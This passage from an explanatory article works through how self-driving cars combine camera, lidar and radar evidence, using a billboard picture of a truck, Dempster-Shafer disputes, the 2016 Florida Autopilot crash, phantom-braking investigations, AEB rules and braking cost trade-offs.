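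The invented test set of 10,000 boxes had 190 real trucks per picture. Suppose the car then gets two more pieces of evidence. Its lidar return looks like a thin panel, because pulses pass just beside the edge where the side of a truck would have stopped them. This happens with half of all pictures but only 1 percent of real trucks, so it favours the picture 50 to 1. The object also appears to be overhead, as 80 percent of pictures and 0.8 percent of trucks do, which favours the picture 100 to 1. (All these rates are illustrative.)

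| Evidence | Likelihood ratio, truck to picture | Odds, truck to picture | Probability of a real truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 190 to 1 | 99.5% |
| Class score of 0.95 | About 1 | 190 to 1 | 99.5% |
| Flat-panel return | 1/50 | 3.8 to 1 | 79% |
| Overhead position | 1/100 | 0.038 to 1 | 4% |

The class score doesn't help distinguish a real truck from a sharp picture of one, because both produce the same score. The flat panel is strong evidence of a picture, but a real truck is still more likely because trucks were so much more common to begin with. A picture becomes the more likely explanation only when both cues are combined.

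Those odds depend on how many real trucks there are on the road for each picture of one. If there were 19,000 trucks per picture, the same two cues would leave a 79 percent chance that the truck is real. With one truck per picture, the flat panel alone would reduce that chance to 2 percent.

Some of the real trucks in the remaining 4 percent are on bridges, out of the car's path. Others are at the top of a rise in the road, and the car will reach them. The calculation also leaves out buses, containers and everything else that can score 0.95 as a truck. A full version would give each its own odds.

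A check that finds nothing is also evidence, though usually weaker. If the lidar checks for a flat panel and doesn't find one, the result favours a real truck by only 99 to 50, or about 2 to 1. The software can use this result only if it has a record that the check ran. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer makes the related point that changing a probability in response to new information is strictly legitimate only if the model includes the rules for what information could have arrived. A check that sends a report only when it finds a panel doesn't meet this condition, because a missing report could also mean that the sensor is dirty.

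### When the two cues are not independent

Multiplying by 1/50 and then by 1/100 assumes that a real truck with a flat-panel return is no more likely to appear overhead than any other truck. The second ratio should really come only from cases that have already passed the first check:

$$\frac{P(\text{overhead}\mid \text{truck, flat})}{P(\text{overhead}\mid \text{picture, flat})}$$

There are good reasons to doubt the assumption. A bridge parapet can hide most of a truck, so the lidar reaches only a flat strip of the truck's side. A lidar tilted slightly on its mount could also distort both measurements at once.

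Counting cases shows how much this matters. Of 190,000 real trucks and 1,000 pictures, 1,900 trucks and 500 pictures give a flat-panel return. If 400 of those pictures appear overhead, the result depends on how many of the 1,900 trucks do:

| Share of the flat-looking trucks that appear overhead | Trucks | Pictures | Probability of a real truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (independent cues) | 15 | 400 | 4% |
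| 5% | 95 | 400 | 19% |
| 10% | 190 | 400 | 32% |
| 50% | 950 | 400 | 70% |

Each cue alone is exactly as good in the last row as in the first, so a manufacturer that tests the two checks separately would never notice the difference. Measuring the overlap takes a lot of driving, because if the cues were independent, there would be only about 15 such trucks in 190,000.

*MathTheoryofEvidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016), a retrospective on an influential book about evidence, argues that mathematics can't settle whether two pieces of evidence are independent, so someone has to judge this before applying the formula. For a car, data can at least inform that judgment. Until the data exist, it seems wise to give the second cue much less weight than tests of that cue alone suggest.

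### Averaging and multiplying

Many systems don't have measured likelihood ratios. They have two networks that each output a probability for each reading, and the software has to merge them. The obvious choices are to average the two probabilities for each reading, or to multiply them and rescale the products so that they add up to 1.

| Camera: solid obstacle | Lidar: solid obstacle | Average | Multiplied and rescaled |
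|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.997 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

If the two readings are equally likely beforehand, a lidar probability of 0.50 means that the lidar data favor neither. Multiplying the probabilities then correctly leaves the camera's result unchanged, while averaging pulls it toward 0.50. Multiplying also treats agreement as extra evidence, which is right only when the measurements are independent, and two networks that share a camera image are not. One extreme probability can also determine the result, so a badly calibrated 0.001 causes a much larger error than it would in an average.

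Multiplying the odds can also count the same background knowledge twice. Suppose two networks have each learned that there are 190 trucks for every picture, and neither can tell anything from the current scene. Both report odds of 190 to 1. Multiplying gives 36,100 to 1, even though the scene has added no evidence. To correct this, the software has to divide the product by the starting odds once for every network after the first.

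### Two doctors who are each 99 percent sure

In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised an example that people still argue about. Two doctors examine a patient. One assigns a probability of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Averaging leaves meningitis and concussion at 0.495 each. Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors considered possible.

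Zadeh criticized Dempster's rule, part of a theory of evidence developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. The theory assigns weights called masses to sets of possibilities as well as to single ones. Shafer explains it with a witness named Betty, who reports that a tree has fallen on a car. Witnesses like Betty have been reliable 90 percent of the time, so "the tree fell" gets a mass of 0.9. The other 0.1 goes to "it fell or it didn't", because an unreliable witness may still happen to be right.

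Dempster's rule multiplies the masses from two sources and gives each product to whatever the two sets have in common:

$$m(A)=\frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B\cap C=A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C),\qquad K=\sum_{B\cap C=\varnothing} m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

$K$ is the conflict, the sum of the products whose sets have nothing in common. The rule discards it and rescales the rest. For the two doctors, $K$ is 0.9999, so the result depends entirely on the remaining 0.0001, which is assigned to the tumour.

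The same thing could happen in a car. If a camera network gives "truck" 0.99 and "bridge" 0.01, and a lidar network gives "billboard" 0.99 and "bridge" 0.01, the rule gives "bridge" a score of 1.

The zeros cause most of the trouble. If each doctor gives the other's diagnosis a probability of 0.001 and lowers their own from 0.99 to 0.989, multiplying yields about 48 percent each for meningitis and concussion and 5 percent for the tumour. Softmax scores are never exactly zero, which helps, but they can be close enough to zero to have nearly the same effect.

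### What the rule's defenders reply

*A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (Cohen, 2013) reports Shafer's reply that the answer is correct if both experts are perfectly reliable. The first rules out concussion and the second rules out meningitis, so only the tumour is left. If the experts are not perfectly reliable, the user should discount them in advance by moving some of their mass to "any of these", as in Betty's case.

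Cohen tried this on a version with two analysts. One works from photographs and is 99 percent sure that an object is a field. The other works from information from human sources and is 99 percent sure that it is a building. Both give the remaining 1 percent to a forest. Discounting the first analyst by 1 percent and the second by 2 percent gives the field 66 percent, the building 32 percent and the forest only about 1 percent. This removes the absurd result, but the field now has twice the support of the building because of a one-point difference in discounts that nobody could justify. With discounts of 29 and 30 percent, the field and the building get nearly equal support.

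Other defenders blame the way Zadeh set up the problem. R Project's *Zadeh Example* argues that each doctor considered only two diseases, so their lists should be joined with an "or". This puts 98 percent of the mass on "meningitis or concussion". Converting the masses back into probabilities gives 0.495 each for meningitis and concussion and 0.01 for the tumour, the same as averaging. The philosopher and computer scientist Rolf Haenni suggested, among other things, that the patient might have more than one disease. The billboard with a truck on it is the same kind of case, since both confident reports are true.

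Philippe Smets, another developer of the theory, preferred to keep the conflict in the result. According to *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009), he left out the rescaling and allowed for the truth to lie outside the list. The doctors' result is then 0.0001 for the tumour and 0.9999 for "none of the above". In a car, a result like this would indicate that the software's list of possibilities is probably missing something.

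The critics are not satisfied. Dezert and Smarandache, in *DSmT*, object that Zadeh meant the diseases to exclude each other, and ask why Haenni discounted the doctors by 20 percent and not by 15 or 22. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts discounting when someone has prior information about reliability, but rejects it as a repair after a bad result. Dezert and Smarandache favour rules that put the conflict somewhere else:

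| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Multiplying, or Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Joining the lists with "or" | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999, mostly "meningitis or concussion" |
| Yager's rule | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999, "any of the three" |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | 0 |

The pair prefer proportional redistribution, which returns each piece of conflict to the diseases that caused it. They also describe two professors who grade the same student, one as very good and the other as very bad. Both are right, because one is grading mathematics and the other English. The pair use this example to show that sources can conflict without being unreliable, but it is an even better argument for asking two separate questions in the first place.

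Shafer is right that the rule follows from its inputs, but Cohen identifies a real weakness. The theory requires the user to judge a source's reliability as if its report were still unknown, so a conflict between reports can't count as evidence about reliability. Cohen proposes checking the assumptions before combining the reports. The software would check whether both sources are reliable, whether they are independent, and whether some other explanation would account for both reports. For the truck and the panel, a picture of a truck would be such an explanation.

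Changing the rule wouldn't solve the billboard problem. Suppose the camera gives "truck" a mass of 0.95 and the lidar gives "picture" a mass of 0.95, and each leaves 0.05 open. Dempster's rule then gives 49 percent to each. If the software adds the 190 to 1 odds as a third source, the two reports cancel out and the truck is back at 99.5 percent. To do better, the software needs the likelihood ratios, which compare how often trucks and pictures cause each of these reports.

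### Early and late fusion

Late fusion combines finished results, such as the lists of boxes from a camera and a lidar. Engineers can calibrate and inspect each list separately, and easily apply the odds calculation. But details are lost before the lists are combined. If the lidar's list contains only "object, 100 metres", the software no longer has the information that road was visible underneath the object.

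Early fusion gives the raw camera and lidar measurements, or features computed from them, to one network. The network could learn that a thin surface 5 metres up with the colours of a truck isn't a truck, but only if its training data contain such scenes. In ordinary traffic, the camera alone nearly always identifies trucks correctly, so training does little to make the network check the camera against the lidar.

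Fusion has to merge positions as well as classes, usually by giving more weight to the measurement with the smaller stated error. For example, a camera might place a large picture of a truck on a billboard at 50 metres, while the lidar correctly places the billboard at 100 metres. If the camera's stated error is 5 metres and the lidar's is 0.2, the weighted average is 99.9 metres. If the camera's error is wrongly stated as 0.2 metres too, the average is 75 metres, where there is no object. Beemelmanns and colleagues warn that badly calibrated scores and position errors can make tracking and planning brittle. Before averaging, a sensible system checks whether the two positions could belong to the same object, and keeps them separate if they couldn't.

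### The most alarming sensor and the majority vote

Some systems skip probabilities and combine decisions. The car can brake if any sensor reports an obstacle, if all of them do, or if most of them do. Suppose each of three sensors misses 2 percent of real obstacles and reports a false one in 1 percent of clear scenes, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Obstacles missed | False alarms in clear scenes |
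|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 2% | 1% |
| Any of the three | 0.0008% | 3% |
| All three | 5.9% | 0.0001% |
| At least two of the three | 0.12% | 0.03% |

The majority vote improves on a single sensor in both columns here, but it could easily fail at the billboard. The camera detects a truck and the radar gets a strong echo from the steel frame, so they outvote the lidar. Both are working properly, but neither has measured whether the lane is blocked. A majority vote counts every sensor equally on every question, even when a sensor provides little information about it.

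Extra votes from similar sensors add little. In the EyeDAS tests on dashcam pictures, all seven detectors accepted most of the billboard pictures as real objects, so a majority vote among them would probably have done the same. If the car instead acted on whichever sensor reported the greatest danger, it would react to almost any picture that its camera system mistook for a real object.

### Sixty images of the same billboard

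A car can also combine evidence over time, where the readings are much more dependent on each other. Suppose the software wrongly treats a class score of 0.95 as odds of 19 to 1 that there is a solid truck, and multiplies the odds from successive images together. After five images, or a sixth of a second at 30 images a second, the odds reach about 2.5 million to 1, even though the same print has only produced the same score five times.

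For averages, statisticians have a simple formula for how many independent measurements $n$ correlated ones are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors on any two images. With a correlation of 0.9, 60 images are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. The formula doesn't apply exactly to likelihood ratios, but it shows the scale of the problem.

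Later images help when they show a change in something such as the object's size or height in the image. The software should therefore use the change over a whole second as one piece of evidence, instead of counting each image's class score again.

The system also has to be able to revise its conclusions when new evidence arrives. Dezert and Smarandache give an example with three possibilities, A, B and C. The first source allows A or C, and the second allows A or B, so Dempster's rule makes A certain. If a third source then allows only B or C, the rule requires dividing by zero. Bayes' rule has the same problem with any reading whose probability has reached zero. A tracker that has assigned zero probability to a real truck can't recover when one pulls out from under the billboard, so engineers should keep the probability of every serious possibility slightly above zero.

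### The dispute over sensor disagreement

Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and its robotaxis run on cameras alone, according to Electrek (2026). In August 2025, Uber's chief executive said that all of Uber's partners combined cameras, radar and lidar, and that this was probably the right solution. Elon Musk replied that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention", as Teslarati reports. He asked which sensor wins when they disagree, and said that Tesla's cars had become safer once the company concentrated on cameras.

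Musk also claimed that Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways because their sensors disagreed. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel, although it did not yet take paying passengers there.

Musk's argument has some merit. A radar that can't distinguish a sign gantry from a stopped truck will add false alarms, and if the system follows whichever sensor reports the greatest danger, those false alarms will make the car brake. If Tesla's older cars combined their sensors in a similar way, removing the radar may well have made them safer. Tesla claims that it did, but has not published data that would separate the effect of removing the radar from the effects of all the other software changes.

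Disagreement between sensors does not, in general, justify removing the lidar. The software doesn't have to choose one sensor over the other, because it can weigh each report by how often trucks and pictures of trucks produce it. A report that carries no information has a likelihood ratio of 1 and changes nothing. Extra evidence makes decisions worse on average only if the software gives it the wrong weight. Removing the lidar would end the disagreement at the billboard, but the image would still be ambiguous and the car would have less evidence to resolve it. Even a car with only cameras can get conflicting evidence, for example when an object's class suggests a truck but its growth in the image suggests a panel.

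By contrast, after more than 200 million miles on real roads, Waymo (2026) calls the combination of cameras, lidar and radar indispensable for fully autonomous driving at scale. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports that Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard engineering, called lidar and radar important to safety "under all conditions". In a talk reported in August 2026, co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said that camera-only systems reach a safety ceiling long before they are good enough to drive with nobody at the wheel. Carscoops (2026) reports that Waymo has driven 220 million miles without a human driver, compared with 380,000 for Tesla.

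Those totals show that a car with several kinds of sensor can work on a large scale, but not that the sensors are the reason, since the companies also differ in their software, their maps and where they drive. Tesla's total is also too small for us to learn much about rare events from it. If a serious crash happened once in a million miles, we would expect an average of 0.38 crashes in 380,000 miles.

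Waymo's examples mostly concern sensors with a blocked or limited view. TechRadar retells Dolgov's story of a car that drove itself back to the depot after a branch caught in its wipers and blocked a camera. Waymo (2026) explains that its sixth-generation cars clean their own cameras and rely on lidar and radar where a camera's view is limited. The camera has a clear view of the billboard, but the lidar still helps because it measures something different.

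The strongest argument for using several kinds of sensor is that their errors are less likely to coincide. A car with only cameras can check a truck's growth in the image and its height above the road, but glare or darkness can spoil both checks at once. Suppose each check fails 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both checks fail once in 10,000 cases. If half of each check's failures come from a shared cause such as glare, both fail about 50 times in 10,000. Lidar emits its own light, so darkness and low sun affect it far less.

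The errors of different sensors aren't fully independent. In tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues, simulated bad weather made the scores of both the camera and lidar detectors less trustworthy. A fusion system that assumed independence would have been most overconfident in those conditions.

Cost used to be the main objection to lidar, but Dolgov said each of Waymo's six hardware generations had cut the price drastically, according to Electrek. TechRadar reports that Dolgov also conceded that cameras alone are "a very reasonable way to go" for a system that only assists a driver or roughly matches human performance. However, the L9 Pro's system only assisted a driver, and it still stopped on an expressway because of a picture.

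## What each mistake costs

The Li Auto L9's needless stop ended in light injuries. The opposite mistake killed a driver near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, drove at 74 mph (119 km/h) into the side of a truck trailer crossing the road. Neither the car nor its driver braked.

### The 2016 crash in Florida

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents in the US but does not regulate vehicles. Its *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the crash, largely from data stored in the car. The truck was turning left across a divided highway in daylight and clear weather. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof. It then travelled about 910 feet (277 metres) further and broke a utility pole on the way.

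Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The driver's last action was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph, almost two minutes before the crash. The collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) were switched on. Nothing in the data suggests that the system detected the truck, either as a moving hazard or a stationary object.

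The car had enough time to stop. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ran its own investigation and concluded in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) that the driver should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds. A car at 74 mph covers about 230 metres in that time, and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared would stop it in about 68 metres.

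The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver stop paying attention for long periods.

According to NHTSA, the brakes did not react because the camera and radar had to agree before the car would brake automatically. The camera system had learned to recognise vehicles from many images of their rear ends, so it would not accept the side of a trailer as a target. The radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. NHTSA notes that the classification software in the Tesla and comparable cars was designed to avoid false braking.

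This was normal for the time. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers, and none had designed its AEB to brake for crossing traffic. When NHTSA tested the Tesla and a Mercedes C300 on a track, neither responded effectively to an artificial vehicle crossing its path. An industry research project had concluded in 2011 that such braking was unlikely to be ready soon, partly because it might cause too many false activations. NHTSA closed its investigation without finding a defect, since the system had worked as designed.

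### Did the car mistake the trailer for a road sign?

Soon after the crash became public, Elon Musk reportedly wrote on Twitter that Tesla's radar tuned out anything that looked like an overhead road sign, to avoid false braking. But Tesla told US Senate staff that its engineers had two theories, according to a press report quoted in flyingpenguin's *Tesla Learning is Oxymoronic*. Either the camera and radar had both failed to detect the trailer, or the camera had missed it and the computer had dismissed the radar signal as false, possibly as an echo from an overpass or sign.

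If the sign theory is right, the Tesla treated a truck as a sign, which is the reverse of the L9 treating a picture on a billboard as a truck. The theory is plausible because a trailer seen from the side is a wide metal surface with open road visible underneath. But it can't be the whole explanation, because even if the software had accepted the radar signal, the car would not have braked unless the camera had also recognised the trailer.

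Tesla gave the radar a larger role later that year. In its announcement, reprinted in Tech Insider's *Upgrading Autopilot*, the company wrote that needless braking would be very annoying at best and could cause injury at worst. It added that an overhead sign on a rise often looks on radar like something the car is about to hit. According to Fortune (2016), Tesla planned to use radar data from its cars to build a "whitelist" of harmless signs and bridges. The cars would start braking on radar evidence only once the data showed that false braking would be rare.

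Inverse's *Radar in Tesla's Autopilot Update will See Beyond Human Eyes* reports that Musk told reporters the new version would have avoided crashes like the one in Florida. Similar crashes still happened. In March 2019, a Tesla using driver assistance drove under a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and also lost its roof, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. In July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia, in a fatal crash that NHTSA reviewed. Tesla had stopped fitting radar to that model two years earlier, so a radar filter for overhead signs can't explain the Virginia crash.

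### Investigations into false braking

US regulators have also investigated cars that braked for no visible reason, which owners call phantom braking. The largest recent cases involve Tesla and Honda:

| Vehicles | Function that braked | Number covered | Complaints to NHTSA | Crashes | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | Cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving | 695,000 | 1,182 | 0 | 0 |
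| Honda CR-V and Accord | AEB | 2,997,604 | 1,294 | 47 | 93 incidents |
| Honda Insight and Passport | AEB | 295,125 | 106 | 3 | 8 people |

The Tesla investigation began in February 2022, when NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) listed 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars. It ended on 29 June 2026 without a recall. By then Tesla had passed on many more customer reports, and the total, excluding duplicates, was 25,900, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026).

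Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Most pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. In its closing notice, the agency added that ending the probe was not a finding that no defect exists.

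New reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla's software updates in early 2022 probably helped, but some owners may have stopped reporting. NHTSA noticed that complaints rose and fell with news coverage.

The agency also found that some of the pattern in Tesla's data coincided with the company's removal of radar in mid-2021. The timing alone doesn't show that the removal caused the pattern, but it counts against the idea that removing radar made false braking rarer.

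Honda's case concerns AEB itself, which Honda calls the Collision Mitigation Braking System. NHTSA opened the investigation in 2022 and later added 1.3 million vehicles to it, according to TFLcar's *NHTSA Expands Probe Into Honda Phantom Braking Issue Affecting 3 Million Cars*. NHTSA counts 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that "may relate" to the alleged defect. Quartz's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* cites 112 injury reports, probably because some incidents hurt several people. Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits. Many owners replied that dealers could not reproduce the problem or had called it normal.

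RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations* still listed this investigation as open in April 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced its closure since. The agency moved a separate investigation of the Honda Insight and Passport to its second stage in January 2025. By then, the agency had 475 reports from owners and Honda combined, according to its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*. RecallCheck lists a similar investigation of the Fisker Ocean, an electric SUV, as closed.

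Honda has changed its software. A bulletin for dealers, American Honda's *2018–20 Accord/2017–19 CR-V CMBS Software Update* (2026), warned on 24 July that programming issues might cause "unexpected vehicle deceleration". A week later, Honda replaced it with *2018–20 Accord, Accord Hybrid / 2017–19 CR-V Honda Sensing Software Update* (2026). This version no longer mentioned the programming issues and described the update as a way to "enhance driver experience", although the software's program numbers were the same. Both versions call it a product update, not a recall.

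Honda also won in court in April 2026, when a jury rejected a lawsuit by CR-V and Accord owners, according to Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda*. Honda argued that its system helps reduce rear-end collisions and that the owner's manuals explain its limits.

The number of complaints is a poor guide to the danger. Per 100,000 vehicles, NHTSA received about 170 complaints about the Teslas and 43 about the Honda CR-V and Accord, but only the Hondas have crashes on record. This is probably because the Teslas usually slowed down for a moment, while emergency braking can be much harder. None of these documents mentions billboards, so they show what false braking can lead to, but not how often pictures cause it.

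### How many crashes AEB prevents

In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised to make AEB standard on nearly all new cars in the US. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, expected that systems meeting the commitment would reduce rear-end crashes by 40 percent. It forecast that the promise would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025.

Later results are somewhat better. In 2025, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which manufacturers share data with NHTSA, published a large comparison of cars with and without AEB. AEB reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46 percent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. The benefit for pedestrians was much smaller.

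These figures include some, but not all, of the harm from false braking. If an AEB car brakes for a billboard and is hit from behind, a study that counts only how often AEB cars hit the vehicle ahead would miss the crash.

No manufacturer or regulator seems to publish a measured rate of false activations per mile for cars on the road. Complaints can't replace it, because many drivers never report a brief, harmless slowdown, and others may report a justified stop after failing to notice the hazard. Even with a perfect count of incidents, calculating the rate would require the distance driven with the system switched on.

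### Comparing a false stop with a missed obstacle

The harm from a false stop depends mainly on how much speed the car loses and how closely the next car is following. If the driver behind brakes just as hard but starts $t$ seconds later, the gap between the cars shrinks by

$$\text{lost gap} = \Delta v \times t$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed the front car loses. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a typical Tesla slowdown of 15 mph (6.7 metres per second) costs about 10 metres. A full stop from the L9's speed of 77 km/h costs 32 metres.

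| False braking | Gap if the next car is 1 second behind | Gap lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph slowdown from 70 mph | 31 m | 10 m | 21 m left |
| Full stop from 77 km/h | 21 m | 32 m | Collision |

With a two-second gap, the driver behind would have 43 metres and would stop about 11 metres short of the car in front. So the same false stop can be harmless or cause a crash, depending on how closely another car is following, which the forward camera can't detect.

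In the collision in the table, the rear car is moving about 43 km/h faster than the front car when it hits it, assuming both brake at 8 metres per second squared. The Florida car hit the trailer at 119 km/h, with more than seven times the energy it would have had at 43 km/h. But needless braking can do more harm than missed braking. Failing to brake in a slow queue may only dent a bumper, while a needless full stop in front of a heavy truck on an expressway could kill people.

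Drivers affect how much harm each mistake does. In the Tesla complaints, they usually cancelled the false braking with the accelerator. They can also make up for missed braking, but only if they notice the hazard in time. In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA found that the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash in 82 percent of 135 incidents. The sample leaves out every case in which the driver prevented a crash, so 82 percent is not the overall rate at which drivers fail to brake in time.

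Distance matters because a car spends almost all its time with nothing to brake for. Suppose, using invented figures, that cars without automatic emergency braking (AEB) hit the vehicle ahead 600 times per billion miles, that AEB prevents half of these crashes, and that one in 200 false hard stops leads to a crash.

| False hard stops | Crashes caused per billion miles | Crashes prevented per billion miles | Overall effect |
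|---|---|---|---|
| One per million miles | 5 | 300 | 295 fewer crashes |
| One per 100,000 miles | 50 | 300 | 250 fewer crashes |
| One per 10,000 miles | 500 | 300 | 200 more crashes |

In the last row, a typical driver who covers 12,000 miles a year would have only about one false stop in that time. A system could therefore seem fairly reliable to its owner and still do more harm than good. A real comparison would also have to weigh each crash by its severity.

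False braking can also lead to missed braking, because false alarms may prompt drivers to disable the system. Miami Herald (2026) reports that some owners in the Honda lawsuit had stopped driving their cars, although a button turns the system off. If one driver in ten used that button because of false alarms, the system in the example would prevent 270 crashes instead of 300.

### False-activation tests in US and UN rules

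The US standard, FMVSS 127, mostly tests whether a car brakes when it should. Its two false-activation tests cover ordinary situations that have caused errors in older systems. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. Both tests take place at 80 km/h, and the system must not add more than 0.25 g of braking (about 2.5 metres per second squared).

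Neither test includes a picture of a vehicle or a person. The parked cars are solid objects outside the test car's path, and the metal plate is safe to drive over. A system that brakes for every sharp photograph of a truck could pass both. A few test runs also can't reveal rare errors. A car that falsely stops once every 10,000 miles would almost certainly pass unless the test happened to include whatever confuses it.

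Manufacturers don't have to meet the standard yet. The original deadline for large manufacturers was September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving it to September 2031, according to its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. Despite the title, the extension isn't final, and the public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment.

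NHTSA is mainly concerned about missed braking, because 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light. But it is also asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. Manufacturers' replies could provide the missing rates per mile, especially if they separated harmless slowdowns from emergency stops.

UN Regulation 152, which covers AEB in cars and vans in Europe and many other countries, has been in force since 2020. Since July 2024, the EU has required all new cars to have AEB that responds to other vehicles, and since July 2026 it must also respond to pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation requires manufacturers to design AEB to avoid emergency braking when a driver would not recognise an impending collision. A driver would hardly expect to hit a picture on an overhead billboard, so braking for one would seem to break this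 rule. But the regulation's sample scenarios for false reactions involve situations such as turning vehicles and objects beside a bend, not advertisements.

Both sets of rules also involve depictions. Test tracks commonly use a soft foam model of a car, covered with printed panels that look like a real one and built to reflect radar realistically, and cars have to brake for it. A manufacturer that added a check for printed surfaces would need to make sure it rejected billboards but not the test target. Measuring depth would distinguish the two, because the foam car is solid and stands on the road.

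### How ISO 21448 deals with pictures

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards from systems that have no fault but are too limited for the situation, a field engineers call "safety of the intended functionality". It applies when a working camera's detector gives a picture of a truck a confidence score of 0.95. It would also apply to a system like the 2016 Tesla's, which was never designed to brake for crossing trucks. A different standard covers faults such as a broken camera.

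The standard uses the term "triggering condition" for something in a scene that makes a system behave dangerously because of one of its limitations. In the billboard case, the triggering condition is the picture, the limitation is that the detector can't distinguish it from a real truck, and the dangerous behaviour is hard braking with traffic behind. Developers have to look for these conditions, assess the risk and reduce it if it is too high. They might improve the detector, add a height check, limit how hard the car brakes on camera evidence alone, or restrict where the function works.

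ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Analysis and tests can reduce the risk from known hazards, while long drives on varied roads help uncover unknown ones. Pictures on billboards belonged among the known hazards by the time of the L9 crash in 2024, because the phantom tests by Nassi and colleagues date from 2020 and the case of the Tesla and the stop-sign billboard from 2021.

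ISO 21448 does not set a maximum rate of false braking or require a test with a picture of a truck. Developers choose their own limits and have to justify them. This flexibility is reasonable because no fixed list of tests could cover every confusing scene, but two manufacturers can both follow the standard and accept quite different risks. The standard is also voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it, so for now manufacturers mostly decide whether to test a new car with a picture of a truck before selling it.

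## Which action to take when both readings are credible

A car that waits until it is certain about the truck ahead keeps driving towards it, so waiting is also a choice. Assume at first that the car can only brake or drive on. Let $p$ be the probability that a solid truck is in its path, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of braking for a picture, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of not braking for a real truck. Correct choices cost nothing. Braking then costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ on average and driving on costs $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, so braking is cheaper when

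$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

| Cost of missing a truck, compared with a false stop | Brake if p is above |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 10 times as high | 9.1% |
| 100 times as high | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times as high | 0.1% |

Given the flat-panel return and the overhead position, the probability of a real truck was 4 percent, so a picture was 24 times as likely. The car should still brake if hitting a truck is 100 times as bad as stopping for a picture. If a false stop counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.96 for braking and 4 for driving on.

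Such a low threshold would cause a lot of false braking. In cases exactly at the threshold, the car would stop for 100 pictures for every real truck, and the total harm from those false stops would equal the harm from the crash it avoided. Few owners would put up with that. The 100 to 1 ratio is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how the harm from a crash compares with the harm from a false stop on real roads.

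### Easing off as a third option

Most of this trouble comes from allowing only two actions. A car can also ease off, which here means slowing gently while it keeps measuring. These illustrative costs use a brief, needless slowdown as the unit:

| Action | Truck in the path | Only a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 1 | 20 |
| Ease off | 2 | 1 |
| Continue | 1,000 | 0 |

Easing off costs little even if the truck is real, because the car can still brake hard a moment later. To get the average cost of each action, weight its two costs by $p$ and $1-p$:

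| Probability of a truck | Brake hard | Ease off | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8 | 1.8 | 800 |
| 4% | 19.2 | 1.04 | 40 |
| 0.05% | 20.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

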